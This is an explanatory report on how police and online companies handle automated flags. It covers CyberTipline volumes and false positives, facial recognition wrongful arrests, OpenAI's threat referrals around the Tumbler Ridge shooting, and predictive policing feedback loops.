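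The legal scholar Vagle, in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, argues that AI can become a way for police to avoid accountability, whether or not they intend it. In the Tennessee woman's case, for example, the police acknowledged "a few errors", one of which was relying on a partner agency's AI tools. The essay does not measure officers' motives, and there is little experimental evidence that fear of blame grows with workload. A heavy workload might increase that fear indirectly, because an officer who lacks the time to build a case for overruling the software has less to justify the decision with if it goes wrong.

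### From the laboratory to real caseloads

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online, working for an hour or so on a task they had just learned, while detectives and judges know their work much better. But experience does not reliably protect people, since the pilots shut down their engines and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners.

A bigger difference between pilots and moderators may be feedback. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine soon finds out, but a moderator who dismisses a real threat may never hear about it, and the company may not either. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that an institution learns only about errors that somebody detects. If overworked reviewers catch fewer mistakes, an agency may record fewer errors while its decisions get worse.

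A police case also takes days or weeks, so a detective can set aside a doubtful flag and return to it, while laboratory participants usually have to answer immediately. Results from experiments with ten-second limits probably apply more to an officer responding to a live camera alert than to one preparing a warrant application. Court records are a better guide to slower decisions, although the courts in question were reviewing the work of people, not software.

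*Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) draws on a sudden surge in cases in the US federal appeals courts. In 2002 the government set out to clear a backlog of some 56,000 immigration cases. Many people who lost then appealed, mostly to two regional courts, the Second Circuit (which includes New York) and the Ninth (which covers the western states). Caseloads in those two courts rose by more than 40% but changed little in the other circuits.

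Huang studied unrelated civil appeals, such as contract and copyright disputes, in which the only obvious change was that the judges had become busier. He left out the immigration cases because the government's rush may have changed their quality. Before the surge, the Second Circuit overturned at least part of the lower court's ruling in about 10% of the civil appeals, and the Ninth in about 13%. Three years into the surge, the rate had fallen by around four percentage points in each court, or roughly a third. It held steady in the other circuits.

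A second episode supports the same explanation. In 1998, five of the Second Circuit's thirteen judgeships were vacant. Its reversals dropped as the vacancies built up and recovered once new judges arrived. A change in the law or in the judges' politics is unlikely to have caused both the drop and the recovery within about two years.

This is some of the best evidence that overload makes reviewers defer. The overloaded judges deferred to other judges, which shows that this can happen without software. Huang could not tell whether they read the papers less carefully, relied more on their staff or sensibly left decisions to trial judges who had more time. He also warned that the result may have little bearing on criminal appeals, which many circuits put ahead of other cases. Still, if an appeal court with clerks, written arguments and two opposing lawyers defers more under pressure, a caseworker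 with none of those very likely would too.

Overload can also lead to fewer people being prosecuted and imprisoned. Yang (2016), in *Resource Constraints and the Criminal Justice System*, studied federal trial courts that were short of judges. Judges may time their departures in ways related to caseload, so Yang relied on vacancies that followed a judge's death or eligibility for a pension. Prosecutors dismissed more cases when there were vacancies, and the defendants they did prosecute were less likely to go to prison. Yang estimated that the vacancy rate at the time, about 10%, meant 1,000 fewer prison inmates a year.

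In an earlier draft of the article, which covers 433 vacancies between 1999 and 2010, Yang explains why prosecutors would respond to a shortage of judges. Federal law generally requires an indictment within 30 days of an arrest and a trial within 70 days of the indictment. A judge can dismiss the charges if these deadlines are missed, so prosecutors have to choose which cases are worth the court's limited time. When a tenth of judgeships were vacant, prosecutors were between 4% and 27% more likely to decline a case after an arrest, depending on the estimation method, an increase of less than one percentage point. Most of the declined cases involved drugs.

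Yang suggests that prosecutors drop marginal cases with weaker evidence, which is triage more than inattention. A case that rests on an uncorroborated flag might well be one of them. A heavy workload could then lead a prosecutor to drop the case against an innocent person whom an overloaded detective had failed to clear. But the draft cannot establish how many of the people whose cases were dropped were innocent, and some of those cases were presumably sound.

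Defendants did not all benefit equally. During vacancies more of them pleaded guilty, apparently because prosecutors offered better deals to avoid trials. Defendants with private lawyers gained more from this than those with court-appointed ones, and the published article found that defendants held in jail before trial became more likely to receive a prison sentence. A person in jail with an appointed lawyer, after software has wrongly linked them to a crime, may therefore benefit little from a crowded court's leniency.

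## What happens to the millions of automated reports from online companies?

Companies send reports of child sexual exploitation to one American clearinghouse, which passes them to police around the world. The clearinghouse receives millions of reports that nobody can use, and police often cannot tell from a report whether a child is in danger. Companies report threats of violence far less often, because they largely decide for themselves when to call the police. OpenAI's decision not to report a user who later killed eight people has led to dozens of lawsuits.

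### From 21 million reports to a detective's queue

US companies must report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking as well as abuse images. According to NCMEC, more than 2,000 companies have registered to use the CyberTipline, but only about 300 sent reports in 2025, and five of those sent more than 75% of the total. A change to one large company's software can therefore noticeably affect police workloads everywhere.

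Of the 21.3 million reports in 2025, 77% concerned users outside the United States and 14% had no known origin. The remaining 9%, just over two million, concerned users in the United States, and NCMEC could link 1.9 million of these to a state. If the country's 61 regional task forces shared those 1.9 million equally, each would receive about 31,000 a year, or 85 a day including weekends.

The number of new suspects may be lower than 85 a day because companies may report the same user several times. OpenAI also sends supplementary reports when it learns more about a serious case, such as one where the abuse is continuing.

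NCMEC tries to make the queue manageable by picking out the most urgent reports. In 2025 it escalated about 1 in 400 reports, over 53,000 in all, because the case was pressing or a child seemed to be in immediate danger. It found them through alerts from companies, its own alerts and manual review of chats and files.

It also reuses its analysts' work. After an analyst labels a file with details such as the child's estimated age, software recognises the same file whenever a company reports it again. This saves a lot of time, because fewer than half of the 29.4 million images and only 28% of the 26.3 million videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. Pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

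A wrong label could spread just as widely, so analysts review a file at least three times before NCMEC adds its hash to the list it shares with companies. Reviewing most flags three times would be too much work, but here the three reviews can determine how thousands of later matches are labeled.

More than 10% of the companies' reports had too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence took place. Federal agencies can still see these reports, but NCMEC cannot send them to the right local force. NCMEC named 12 companies, including Zoom, Grindr and X.AI, that had this problem in more than half of their reports. Grindr, X.AI and Amazon's AI division were sending noticeably better reports by early 2026, which suggests that they could have included more information all along.

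### Why urgent reports look like empty ones

The volume of reports is a problem for police, and so is deciding which to investigate first, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, which summarises the 66 interviews by Grossman and colleagues. An officer might receive two reports, each about someone who uploaded a single illegal image. One would lead nowhere and the other to a person who is abusing a child, but nothing in the reports shows which is which. With more officers, police could open both sooner, but they would still have to guess at the order.

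Companies cause some of this uncertainty, because even those that send many reports don't necessarily send good ones. Police can do more with a report that includes the uploader's IP address, the time of the incident and the file itself, not just its hash. The reporting form has fields for these details, but some executives don't assign engineers to make sure their systems fill them in correctly. When staff who know how to write a useful report leave, their replacements may have no written instructions.

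NCMEC often loses staff to better-paid jobs at technology companies, and it has been slow to improve the software that links reports about the same offender. Police forces use different programs to manage their cases, so an officer may not see a link even when NCMEC has found one.

The law also prevents NCMEC from telling companies what to do. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that NCMEC is either part of the government or its agent. If NCMEC told a company what to search for, a court might treat the company as a government agent too and throw out evidence the company found without a warrant. NCMEC is therefore reluctant even to put advice on good reporting in writing, so new moderators have to learn from other companies. The Stanford team suggested that a different non-profit publish the advice.

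Interviews can show why officers struggle to rank reports, but not how often they choose the wrong one. Many interviewees also said the system was enormously valuable, and it has led to the rescue of children. The Stanford team asked NCMEC and the task forces to help researchers trace how reports relate to arrests and identified victims. Without that information, nobody can calculate the precision of CyberTipline reports as a whole.

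### Files that nobody has opened

If a company reports an image without having an employee look at it, which would take a few seconds, police may have to spend hours getting a warrant before they open it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. Courts generally let an officer open an image without a warrant if a company employee has already looked at it, because the officer learns nothing that the private search had not already revealed.

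Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open images that only software has matched. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google had reported four email attachments because their hashes matched known abuse images, but no employee had opened them for that report. An officer opened them without a warrant, and the Ninth Circuit ruled the search unconstitutional. The Second Circuit reached a similar view in 2024. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have allowed officers to open matched files without a warrant, reasoning that a hash match leaves almost no doubt about what a file contains.

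Where the stricter rule applies, an officer must ask a judge for a warrant and wait for an answer before viewing the image to see whether it is worth investigating. NCMEC cannot view it first either. The reporting form has a field for whether the company viewed the file, but many companies leave it blank. NCMEC and the police must then treat the file as unopened, even if an employee did look at it.

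Some of these files are viral images that people shared out of outrage or as a misguided joke. They may still be illegal, so companies must report them, and the reporting form has a box for marking them as possible memes. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory, a company that neither views the file nor ticks the box leaves police with an enormous amount of work closing reports that lead nowhere.

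Companies skip viewing the images because they have too few reviewers or want to spare employees from seeing them. Sparing employees is a decent reason, since looking at such images all day can harm people, but it still shifts the work to the police.

Evidence can also be lost while reports wait for review. At the time of the Stanford study, companies had to preserve reported material for only 90 days, and it was often gone by the time officers asked for it. The REPORT Act, which became law in May 2024, extended the period to a year, which gives officers more time to request the material but does not reduce the backlog.

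### Amazon's million withdrawn reports

In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web before using them to train AI models. Its software matched 1,098,047 images and videos to known abuse material, and Amazon removed them all and reported them to NCMEC. These reports made up about 5% of all CyberTipline reports that year. After people reviewed the files, Amazon confirmed 4,376 and withdrew the other reports, 99.60% of the total, as false positives.

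The software had wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand of the items it scanned, but illegal images were so rare that almost every flag was wrong. Amazon had also chosen a loose setting, which matches similar pictures as well as identical ones. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, an Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything.

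Pfefferkorn, who worked on the Stanford study, thinks the reports probably went out automatically, without a person checking them. Amazon's AI division sent NCMEC an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 and more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025.

The files in these reports came from public websites, not customers' accounts, and NCMEC says the reports contained no usable information about an offender or a victim. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that they did not even include the image or its hash. Nobody could have used them to open a case against a suspect, so they did not amount to accusations against a million innocent people. They may account for about half of the reports that contained too little information to determine a location.

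NCMEC may not have spent long on each report, since it contained so little to investigate. But thousands of real abuse images were mixed in with the false reports, and NCMEC could do little about those images until Amazon had reviewed the files and supplied their web addresses.

The reports also misled the public. Amazon had ticked a box labelled "Generative AI" on the form because it had found the files in training data. According to Amazon, none of the files it reported were AI-generated. But when NCMEC released its figures for the first half of 2025, many people took Amazon's 380,000 reports as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images, and a press release for a Senate bill repeated the mistake. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only in January 2026.

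At Amazon Photos, by contrast, human reviewers verify hash matches in customers' photographs. The service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025. Checking most carefully where a mistake could put a customer under suspicion makes sense, but Amazon could also have checked the training data before reporting it, since it later found the people to do so. It chose a loose threshold and reported before reviewing, and there is no evidence that overworked reviewers caused the problem.

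### Meta's tips and the REPORT Act

Police have also complained about tips from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. New Mexico took Meta to trial in early 2026 over the safety of children on its platforms. A special agent from the state's task force testified that many of the tips it received from Meta were "junk", the Guardian reported.

Investigators linked the large number of poor tips to the REPORT Act, which required companies to report enticement and trafficking as well as abuse images and raised the fines for failing to report. NCMEC agrees that the law increased the number of reports. In 2025, enticement reports rose by 158%, to 1.4 million, and trafficking reports rose by 323%.

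The new categories are also harder for software to classify. A company can compare an image with a list of known abuse images, but no such list exists for messages from adults to children, and a message's meaning may depend on the rest of the conversation. Some of the new reports are still plainly valuable. The enticement reports in 2025 included more than 800 about offenders who had travelled to meet a child, and NCMEC says the trafficking figures give a more realistic picture of a crime that companies previously did not have to report.

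Meta replied that it had long supported the police, labelled urgent tips and helped build the software for sorting them. NCMEC likewise credits Meta with supporting its case management tool, which police use to rank and organise reports. But officers still have to deal with the tips not labelled urgent, some of which may be serious.

The special agent was testifying for a state that was suing Meta, and we can't tell from the word "junk" what share of tips were useless. A large share could be lawful material that Meta should never have reported, or real offences with too little evidence to pursue. Better detection would reduce reports of lawful material, but officers would need fuller reports to pursue the real offences. The agent's complaint is consistent with what officers told the Stanford team two years earlier, before the new duties existed.

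### Fathers reported over medical photographs

False reports about identifiable users can do much more damage than Amazon's did. In 2022 Kashmir Hill of The New York Times described two fathers whom Google had reported over photographs of their young sons. Both had taken the pictures for a doctor.

The first, who lived in San Francisco, photographed his son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them. Hash matching would not have caught them because they were new. Google closed his account and reported him, and police obtained warrants for his data, including his searches and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred.

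The investigator had tried to contact the first father, but his email address and phone number both came from Google and had stopped working when the company closed his account. Losing them made it harder for him to clear himself. The second father, in Houston, went to a police station and showed a detective his messages with the paediatrician, which settled the matter. Google did not give either man his account back.

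Google said that its staff review such images before reporting them, and that its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the San Francisco photographs. Even a careful reviewer can misjudge a picture of a naked child without seeing the messages to the doctor. There is no sign that Google's reviewers were rushed, but they lacked the evidence that allowed the police to clear both men. Google could have asked for that evidence before permanently closing the accounts.

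The police check worked in both cases, but it came after the fathers had lost years of email and family photographs. It also depended on the fathers having a record of the doctor's request. A parent who took a similar picture to show a relative or track a rash might have had no messages to show a detective.

### Threats of violence on ChatGPT

OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. It refers far fewer users to the police over threats of violence. On 30 October 2026, the company said in *Community safety report and new protections for teens* that it had made more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, and Rijo reported the figure.

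The law explains much of the difference. OpenAI must report abuse images that it knows about, but it decides whether to report threats using its own test of an "imminent and credible risk". Assessing a threat also takes more interpretation than checking a hash match. OpenAI says the staff who investigate the most serious cases use structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts on difficult ones.

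Two hundred referrals a quarter is about two a day, few enough for staff to discuss each one at length. But OpenAI has not said how many flagged conversations its reviewers read to find them, so their workload is hard to judge from this figure. A team could investigate its 200 most worrying cases thoroughly while skimming thousands of others.

Careful review by OpenAI also does not guarantee that police receive the full conversation. The lawyer for the Brazilian farmer accused of planning to kill his son argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators may have found it hard to judge what he meant.

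OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to including referral counts by country or the number of accounts it bans. To judge the reviewers' decisions, outsiders would also need to know how many referrals were mistaken and how many dangerous users the company failed to refer.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

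OpenAI's reviewers noticed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account. The user described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, but OpenAI only banned the account, according to Fortune (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal.

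The user then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the attack. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people: her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local school. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police.

The lawsuits allege that the company's reviewers found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. The allegations remain unproven, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the head of that team had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role.

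If the lawsuits are right, the reviewers did their job and executives ignored them. OpenAI says the decision followed from a threshold that the company has since lowered. OpenAI's reviewers may well have been busy in June 2025, but nobody has shown that their workload affected the decision.

British Columbia has also sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). To show that a referral would have prevented the attack, the plaintiffs would probably need evidence of what the police would have done with it. OpenAI has asked a US judge to send the victims' lawsuits to Canada, partly because police officers, mental health providers and much of the evidence about causes are there (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*).

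British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national threshold for when AI companies must report a user. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, supports mandatory reporting and says companies should not be left to regulate themselves. The law professor Eric Goldman is more sceptical, saying in Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear. He also worries that strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to people who need them.

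A national threshold would at least take the decision away from a company with a reputation to protect. But a law that punished only missed threats could encourage the same over-reporting that burdens the CyberTipline. If the law also required companies to read each conversation and send the relevant context, police would receive fewer reports and have a better chance of recognising the dangerous cases.

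## Do police check facial recognition matches before making arrests?

Police policies commonly require detectives to find other evidence before arresting someone identified by face recognition software, but detectives in many departments have skipped that step. Journalists and lawyers have named or described at least 18 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a face recognition search. Ordinary checks, such as a call to an employer, would probably have cleared most of them. There is some evidence that detectives skipped these checks because they believed the match, and little that they were too busy.

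### From a camera image to a name

A search starts with a *probe image*, often a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a set of numbers, compares it with every photograph in a database and scores each one for similarity. It then lists the people with the highest scores, and a detective or image examiner picks one of them or rejects them all.

The offender may not be in the database. Police in St. Louis search more than 250,000 mug shots, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). If the offender has never been arrested in the area, everyone on the list of matches is innocent of the crime, and the best match is only the person who looks most like the offender.

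Like the federal guidance, a policy from the Kentucky League of Cities treats a match only as a lead. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy is stricter and requires the officer to establish through other evidence that the matched person is the perpetrator.

### Why look-alikes are hard to rule out

Face recognition software picks people who resemble the offender, so a reviewer who compares the faces is likely to repeat its mistakes. A trained examiner in Michigan reviewed hundreds of possible matches for a man who had stolen watches and chose Robert Williams, who was innocent. She later testified that she "loved" the thickness of his lips and the growth pattern of his facial hair. Detroit paid Williams $300,000.

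The order of the list can also mislead people. The Washington Post cites a 2012 study of fingerprint examiners, who were more likely to declare a false match when the print appeared near the top of a computer's list.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how well people catch false face matches. They used four commercial programs to find pairs of photographs that showed different people but scored as matches. Each of 801 volunteers judged 12 pairs from one program, nine of different people and three of the same person. The volunteers received no training, had no time limit and did not see the software's verdict.

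The experiment compared settings by their *false match rate*, the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts. Volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest range (between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000) and 21% in the strictest (between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million). A strict setting removes the obvious mistakes, so the false matches that remain are between strangers who look alike. Volunteers also recognised only 67% of the true matches, so police relying on them would have lost some good leads.

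Strict settings are still much safer. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, a million comparisons between different people would produce about 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who accepted 8.5% of them would let through 85. At 1 in 100,000, the same comparisons would produce about ten false matches, and reviewers who accepted 21% would let through about two. But even at the stricter rate, a single search of 250,000 mug shots would produce two or three false matches. A strict setting would not help at all if the program always returned its closest candidates, whatever their scores.

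Police reviewers probably face a harder task than the volunteers did. The experiment used clear photographs and showed one pair at a time, whereas a detective may have a blurry image and a long list of candidates. But Edakoth and colleagues chose the most similar pairs within each range, and they expect trained examiners to do better. Reviewers' error rates also depended on the software, varying nearly twofold between programs of similar accuracy.

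### Why a witness may not help

A line-up is a weak check on a match, because the witness may only be confirming the resemblance that the software found. The ACLU (2024) argued in a court brief that an identification based solely on a search result is inherently suggestive. The other people in the line-up usually look less like the offender, because they weren't picked from a database of thousands for their resemblance. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told The Washington Post that police may effectively "trick" a witness in this way, even unknowingly.

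Police in St. Louis made the problem worse by steering the witness, a security guard named Michael Feldman. Two men had beaten him on a train platform, leaving him with a brain injury and almost no memory of the attack. Detectives searched with an image in which a hood and surgical mask partly hid an attacker's face, although the software's manual called for a high-quality picture. The results included Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the scene.

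Eight months after the attack, officers showed Feldman six photographs. He first discarded Gatlin's and pointed to another man. A detective then encouraged him to imagine the two men in stocking caps, and when Feldman picked Gatlin, the detective accepted the choice. When police filed the complaint, their only other evidence was the facial recognition match. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, in part because he had removed an ankle monitor while on release. After watching the body-camera video, a judge ruled that the identification could not be used, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

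### What the Washington Post found

Reporters at The Washington Post identified 75 police departments that used face recognition and obtained records from 40 of them about cases that led to arrests. Seventeen of those departments gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches. Fifteen of the other 23, spread across 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these arrests broke the departments' own rules.

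This shows that the practice is widespread, but not how often each department does it or whether the people arrested were innocent. In Florence, Kentucky, police made four such arrests. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still pending when the investigation appeared. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, defended the officers, saying they must be allowed to use "common sense and available methods". His argument is more persuasive for a clear photograph of a distinctive face than for a blurry video of a hooded man.

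Some departments may have stronger evidence than their records show. Several denied making arrests on a match alone but declined to provide documents that would support this. Departments that keep no detailed records could be better or worse than the 23 that reporters could assess.

The investigation also examined all eight wrongful arrests known at the time and concluded that basic police work could probably have ruled out most of the suspects. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, by Yu and Wessler, describes similar omissions in a longer list compiled for the ACLU. The table combines examples from both.

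| Person arrested | Where and when | Evidence that pointed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, 2019 | DNA and fingerprints from the scene |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit, 2019 | Full tattoo sleeves, which the suspect lacked |
| Kimberlee Williams | Oklahoma, on Maryland warrants, 2021 | Social media posts that placed her in Oklahoma |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | She was eight months pregnant, unlike the suspect |
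| Jason Vernau | Miami, 2024 | The time stamp on his bank transaction |
| Trevis Williams | New York, 2025 | He was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect |

The software correctly identified Vernau as the man in the bank's video, but the video showed him cashing a legitimate $1,500 cheque. Police were investigating a fraudulent $36,000 cheque, and a bank investigator had sent them the wrong clip. A more accurate face recognition program would have made no difference. Police needed to check that the man in the video had committed the crime, and his bank records would have shown that he had not.

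Detectives can also spoil a check by pressing someone for the answer they expect. In 2022 Maryland police pressured a probation officer into identifying Alonzo Sawyer as the man who had attacked a bus driver. Sawyer's wife confronted the probation officer, who then apologised and withdrew the identification.

### How many wrongful arrests are there?

Known cases have roughly doubled since the Post's investigation. Yu and Wessler named 14 people in spring 2026, and the ACLU had counted at least 15 by the end of June, according to *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (Lancaster, 2026). That count seems to leave out Vernau, perhaps because the software identified the right man. It also seems to leave out Alain Vizcay Osorio, the Nebraska man who sued a Kentucky detective after his arrest for cheque fraud, and the Florida father whose case Payne reported in September.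 Adding these three brings the total to at least 18.

Supporters can fairly reply that 18 wrongful arrests since 2019 are few compared with the number of searches. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) found that police in 15 states had used the software in more than 1,000 investigations over four years. Clearview AI, one supplier, has told potential investors that 3,100 departments use its tools. Police also credit facial recognition with solving difficult cases, including many from the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. But federal agents in that investigation also gathered phone location data and social media posts.

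Most searches may well produce useful leads or no lead at all. But nobody can calculate how often they result in a wrongful arrest, because nobody counts all the searches or mistakes. Few departments keep records, and police and prosecutors often don't tell defendants that they used the software.

Facial recognition software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear comparison photographs. But Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told The Washington Post that nobody had independently tested it the way police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list of possible matches.

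### Jalil Richardson's 86 days in jail

In one case, a useful check might have taken little effort. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he had met in a supermarket car park. When he learned that the car was stolen, he reported it to the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. Investigators obtained surveillance video from a Publix supermarket and ran the seller's image through face recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match.

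The 85% figure is a similarity score on the face recognition program's own scale, not the probability that Richardson had sold the car. Such a score does not show where someone was at the time of a crime, and several people in a large database might score as highly as Richardson did.

Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. His address alone could not clear him, but it should have prompted a detective to ask where he had been. His time cards showed that he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. In Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026), Richardson said that investigators never contacted him to find out whether he had been in Florida.

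A detective could have asked Richardson for his alibi and then called his employer. This might have taken an hour of work, plus a wait for the records. If the employer had required a court order, the check would have taken longer, but still far less time than Richardson spent in custody. A detective worried about warning a guilty suspect could have approached the employer first.

Police arrested Richardson in North Carolina, where he spent 33 days in jail before his extradition to Jacksonville, where he spent another 53. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. Richardson says he lost his job, his home and custody of two children (Oladeji, 2026, *North Carolina man says AI misidentification led to wrongful arrest*).

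Skipping the call to Richardson's employer may have saved the detective time, but it did not save the criminal justice system time overall, because correcting the mistake involved officials in two states. Holding and transporting Richardson almost certainly cost the public more than the call would have.

### The Osorio ruling

In November 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith let Osorio's lawsuit proceed and ruled that the Constitution itself forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", ID Tech reports. He also denied, for now, the detective, Ryan Kilmer, qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued for damages unless they violated clearly established law. Kilmer works for the police department in Florence, Kentucky, one of the departments in the Post's investigation.

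*Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that the search returned an old booking photograph of Osorio and the Facebook profile of a different man. According to the lawsuit, the two men looked very different, but it does not explain why Kilmer chose Osorio. The conflicting results should have warned him that at least one was wrong. His criminal complaint allegedly said only that he had used "investigatory tools", so a judge reading it would not have known about the second candidate.

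Osorio spent more than two weeks in jail, although he had been at work in Nebraska on the day of the crime. As in Richardson's case, his employer could have cleared him.

Meredith's decision allows the lawsuit to continue but does not establish that Kilmer broke the law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and may produce evidence that he did more to verify the match. Other federal judges do not have to follow the ruling. Still, it gives detectives a personal reason to corroborate a match, since they may have to defend themselves in court if they do not.

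A judge in Cleveland, Ohio, took a similar view in January 2025. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that he compared the match to information from an anonymous informant, which is not enough on its own for probable cause. He threw out evidence that police had obtained with a search warrant based on the match. Failing to corroborate a match may therefore weaken the case against a guilty suspect, in addition to putting innocent people at risk.

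### Were detectives too busy to check?

Workload could explain some of these failures. Detectives who handle many theft and bad-cheque cases may have little time for each, and a match gives them a quick way to close one. But reports of wrongful arrests rarely mention how many other cases the detective had, and in several of the best-documented arrests the detective does not seem to have been rushed.

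In Gatlin's case, the lead detective had studied video, visited homeless shelters and repeatedly called the victim before turning to face recognition. The judge thought the investigators had been "over zealous" in trying to solve the crime. More time might have helped them find better evidence, but they might also have used it to build a case against the wrong man.

Robert Dillon's lawsuit describes a check that police made and then left out of the warrant application. Dillon lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant in Jacksonville Beach where a man had tried to lure a child. According to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), a search of licence-plate records indicated that his vehicles had not been in the county around the time of the crime. The officer allegedly knew this and knew that the image used for the facial recognition search was poor, but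 did not tell the judge either fact. If this is true, lack of time does not explain the omission, because the officer already had the evidence.

The wording of some police records also suggests misplaced trust. One report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", and another said the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified a thief. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* puts much of the blame on lax police work. That is fair when detectives ignored obvious contrary evidence, but software that presents a resemblance as a percentage may encourage them to trust it.

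Investigators can also trust a match because another investigator passed it on. In Kimberlee Williams's case, someone on an email list for police and private investigators ran the search and sent her name to a bank investigator. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that the identification came from face recognition, but told two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's investigation. Detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought they looked similar. All three police forces accepted the unverified match, and two may not have known that it came from software.

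Better records could help separate the effects of workload and trust. For each search, a department would need to log the following:

- The probe image, the candidates returned, their scores and the reviewer's choice.
- The detective's open cases and working hours at the time.
- Each attempt to corroborate the match, with its time and result, including evidence that pointed away from the suspect.
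- The information given to the judge and prosecutor, and the eventual outcome of the case.

Researchers could then compare how the same detectives handled similar matches in busy and quiet periods. If they checked fewer alibis when their caseloads rose, workload would be a likely cause. If they skipped quick checks even in quiet weeks, especially after high similarity scores, misplaced trust in the software would be a more plausible cause. Both could be true, since a busy detective has more reason to rely on a score that looks convincing. Departments would also need to record searches that led to no arrest, because a log of arrests alone would omit the matches that detectives checked and correctly rejected.

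## What does the record of predictive policing and automated gun detection show?

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. Officers in Plainfield, New Jersey, almost entirely ignored its forecasts. In Los Angeles, officers made about twice as many arrests in the places the software picked as in those a human analyst picked. In Chicago, some officers may have used a list meant for preventing shootings to find suspects after shootings happened. Gun detection systems leave much less time for review, since a person may have under a minute to decide whether a bang was a gunshot. Armed police may still turn up even when the reviewer correctly rejects an alert.

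### Who reviews a forecast?

Nobody can check a crime forecast against an alibi, as they can a face match, because the crime has not happened yet. A reviewer can only judge whether the forecast is plausible and decide what to do about it.

When software forecasts where crime will happen, most of the human judgement falls to patrol officers. The best-known program, PredPol (renamed Geolitica in 2021), marked boxes about 500 feet square where it expected a particular type of crime during a shift. An analyst or commander could reject a box, but the officer on the street decided whom to stop there.

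PredPol adapted its method from models of earthquake aftershocks. For each box, it calculated:

expected crime rate = background rate + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since that crime)

The background rate reflects how much crime the area usually has. Each recorded crime raises the forecast for a while, because burglars often return to the same streets. θ is the number of further crimes that each crime is expected to set off, and ω is the rate at which the effect fades. If ω is 0.1 per day, the effect halves about every seven days.

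Forecasts about individuals usually go to a police commander. In late 2013 a Chicago commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record, and warned him not to commit any further crimes. McDaniel was on a list of about 400 people whom the department's software had linked to future violence, and he could hardly prove that he would not be involved.

### How arrests can seem to confirm a forecast

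The formula counts recorded crimes, so it cannot distinguish an area with more crime from one where police look harder. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal drug use, but police record 30 drug offences a month in the first and 20 in the second because they patrol the first more. The software sends extra patrols to the first, where officers then record 20% more offences, or 36 a month. This increase seems to confirm the forecast. If drug use in the second neighbourhood then grew until police recorded 33 offences a month there, the software would still rank the first higher.

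In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) looked for this feedback loop in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they applied a national health survey to a simulated population with Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

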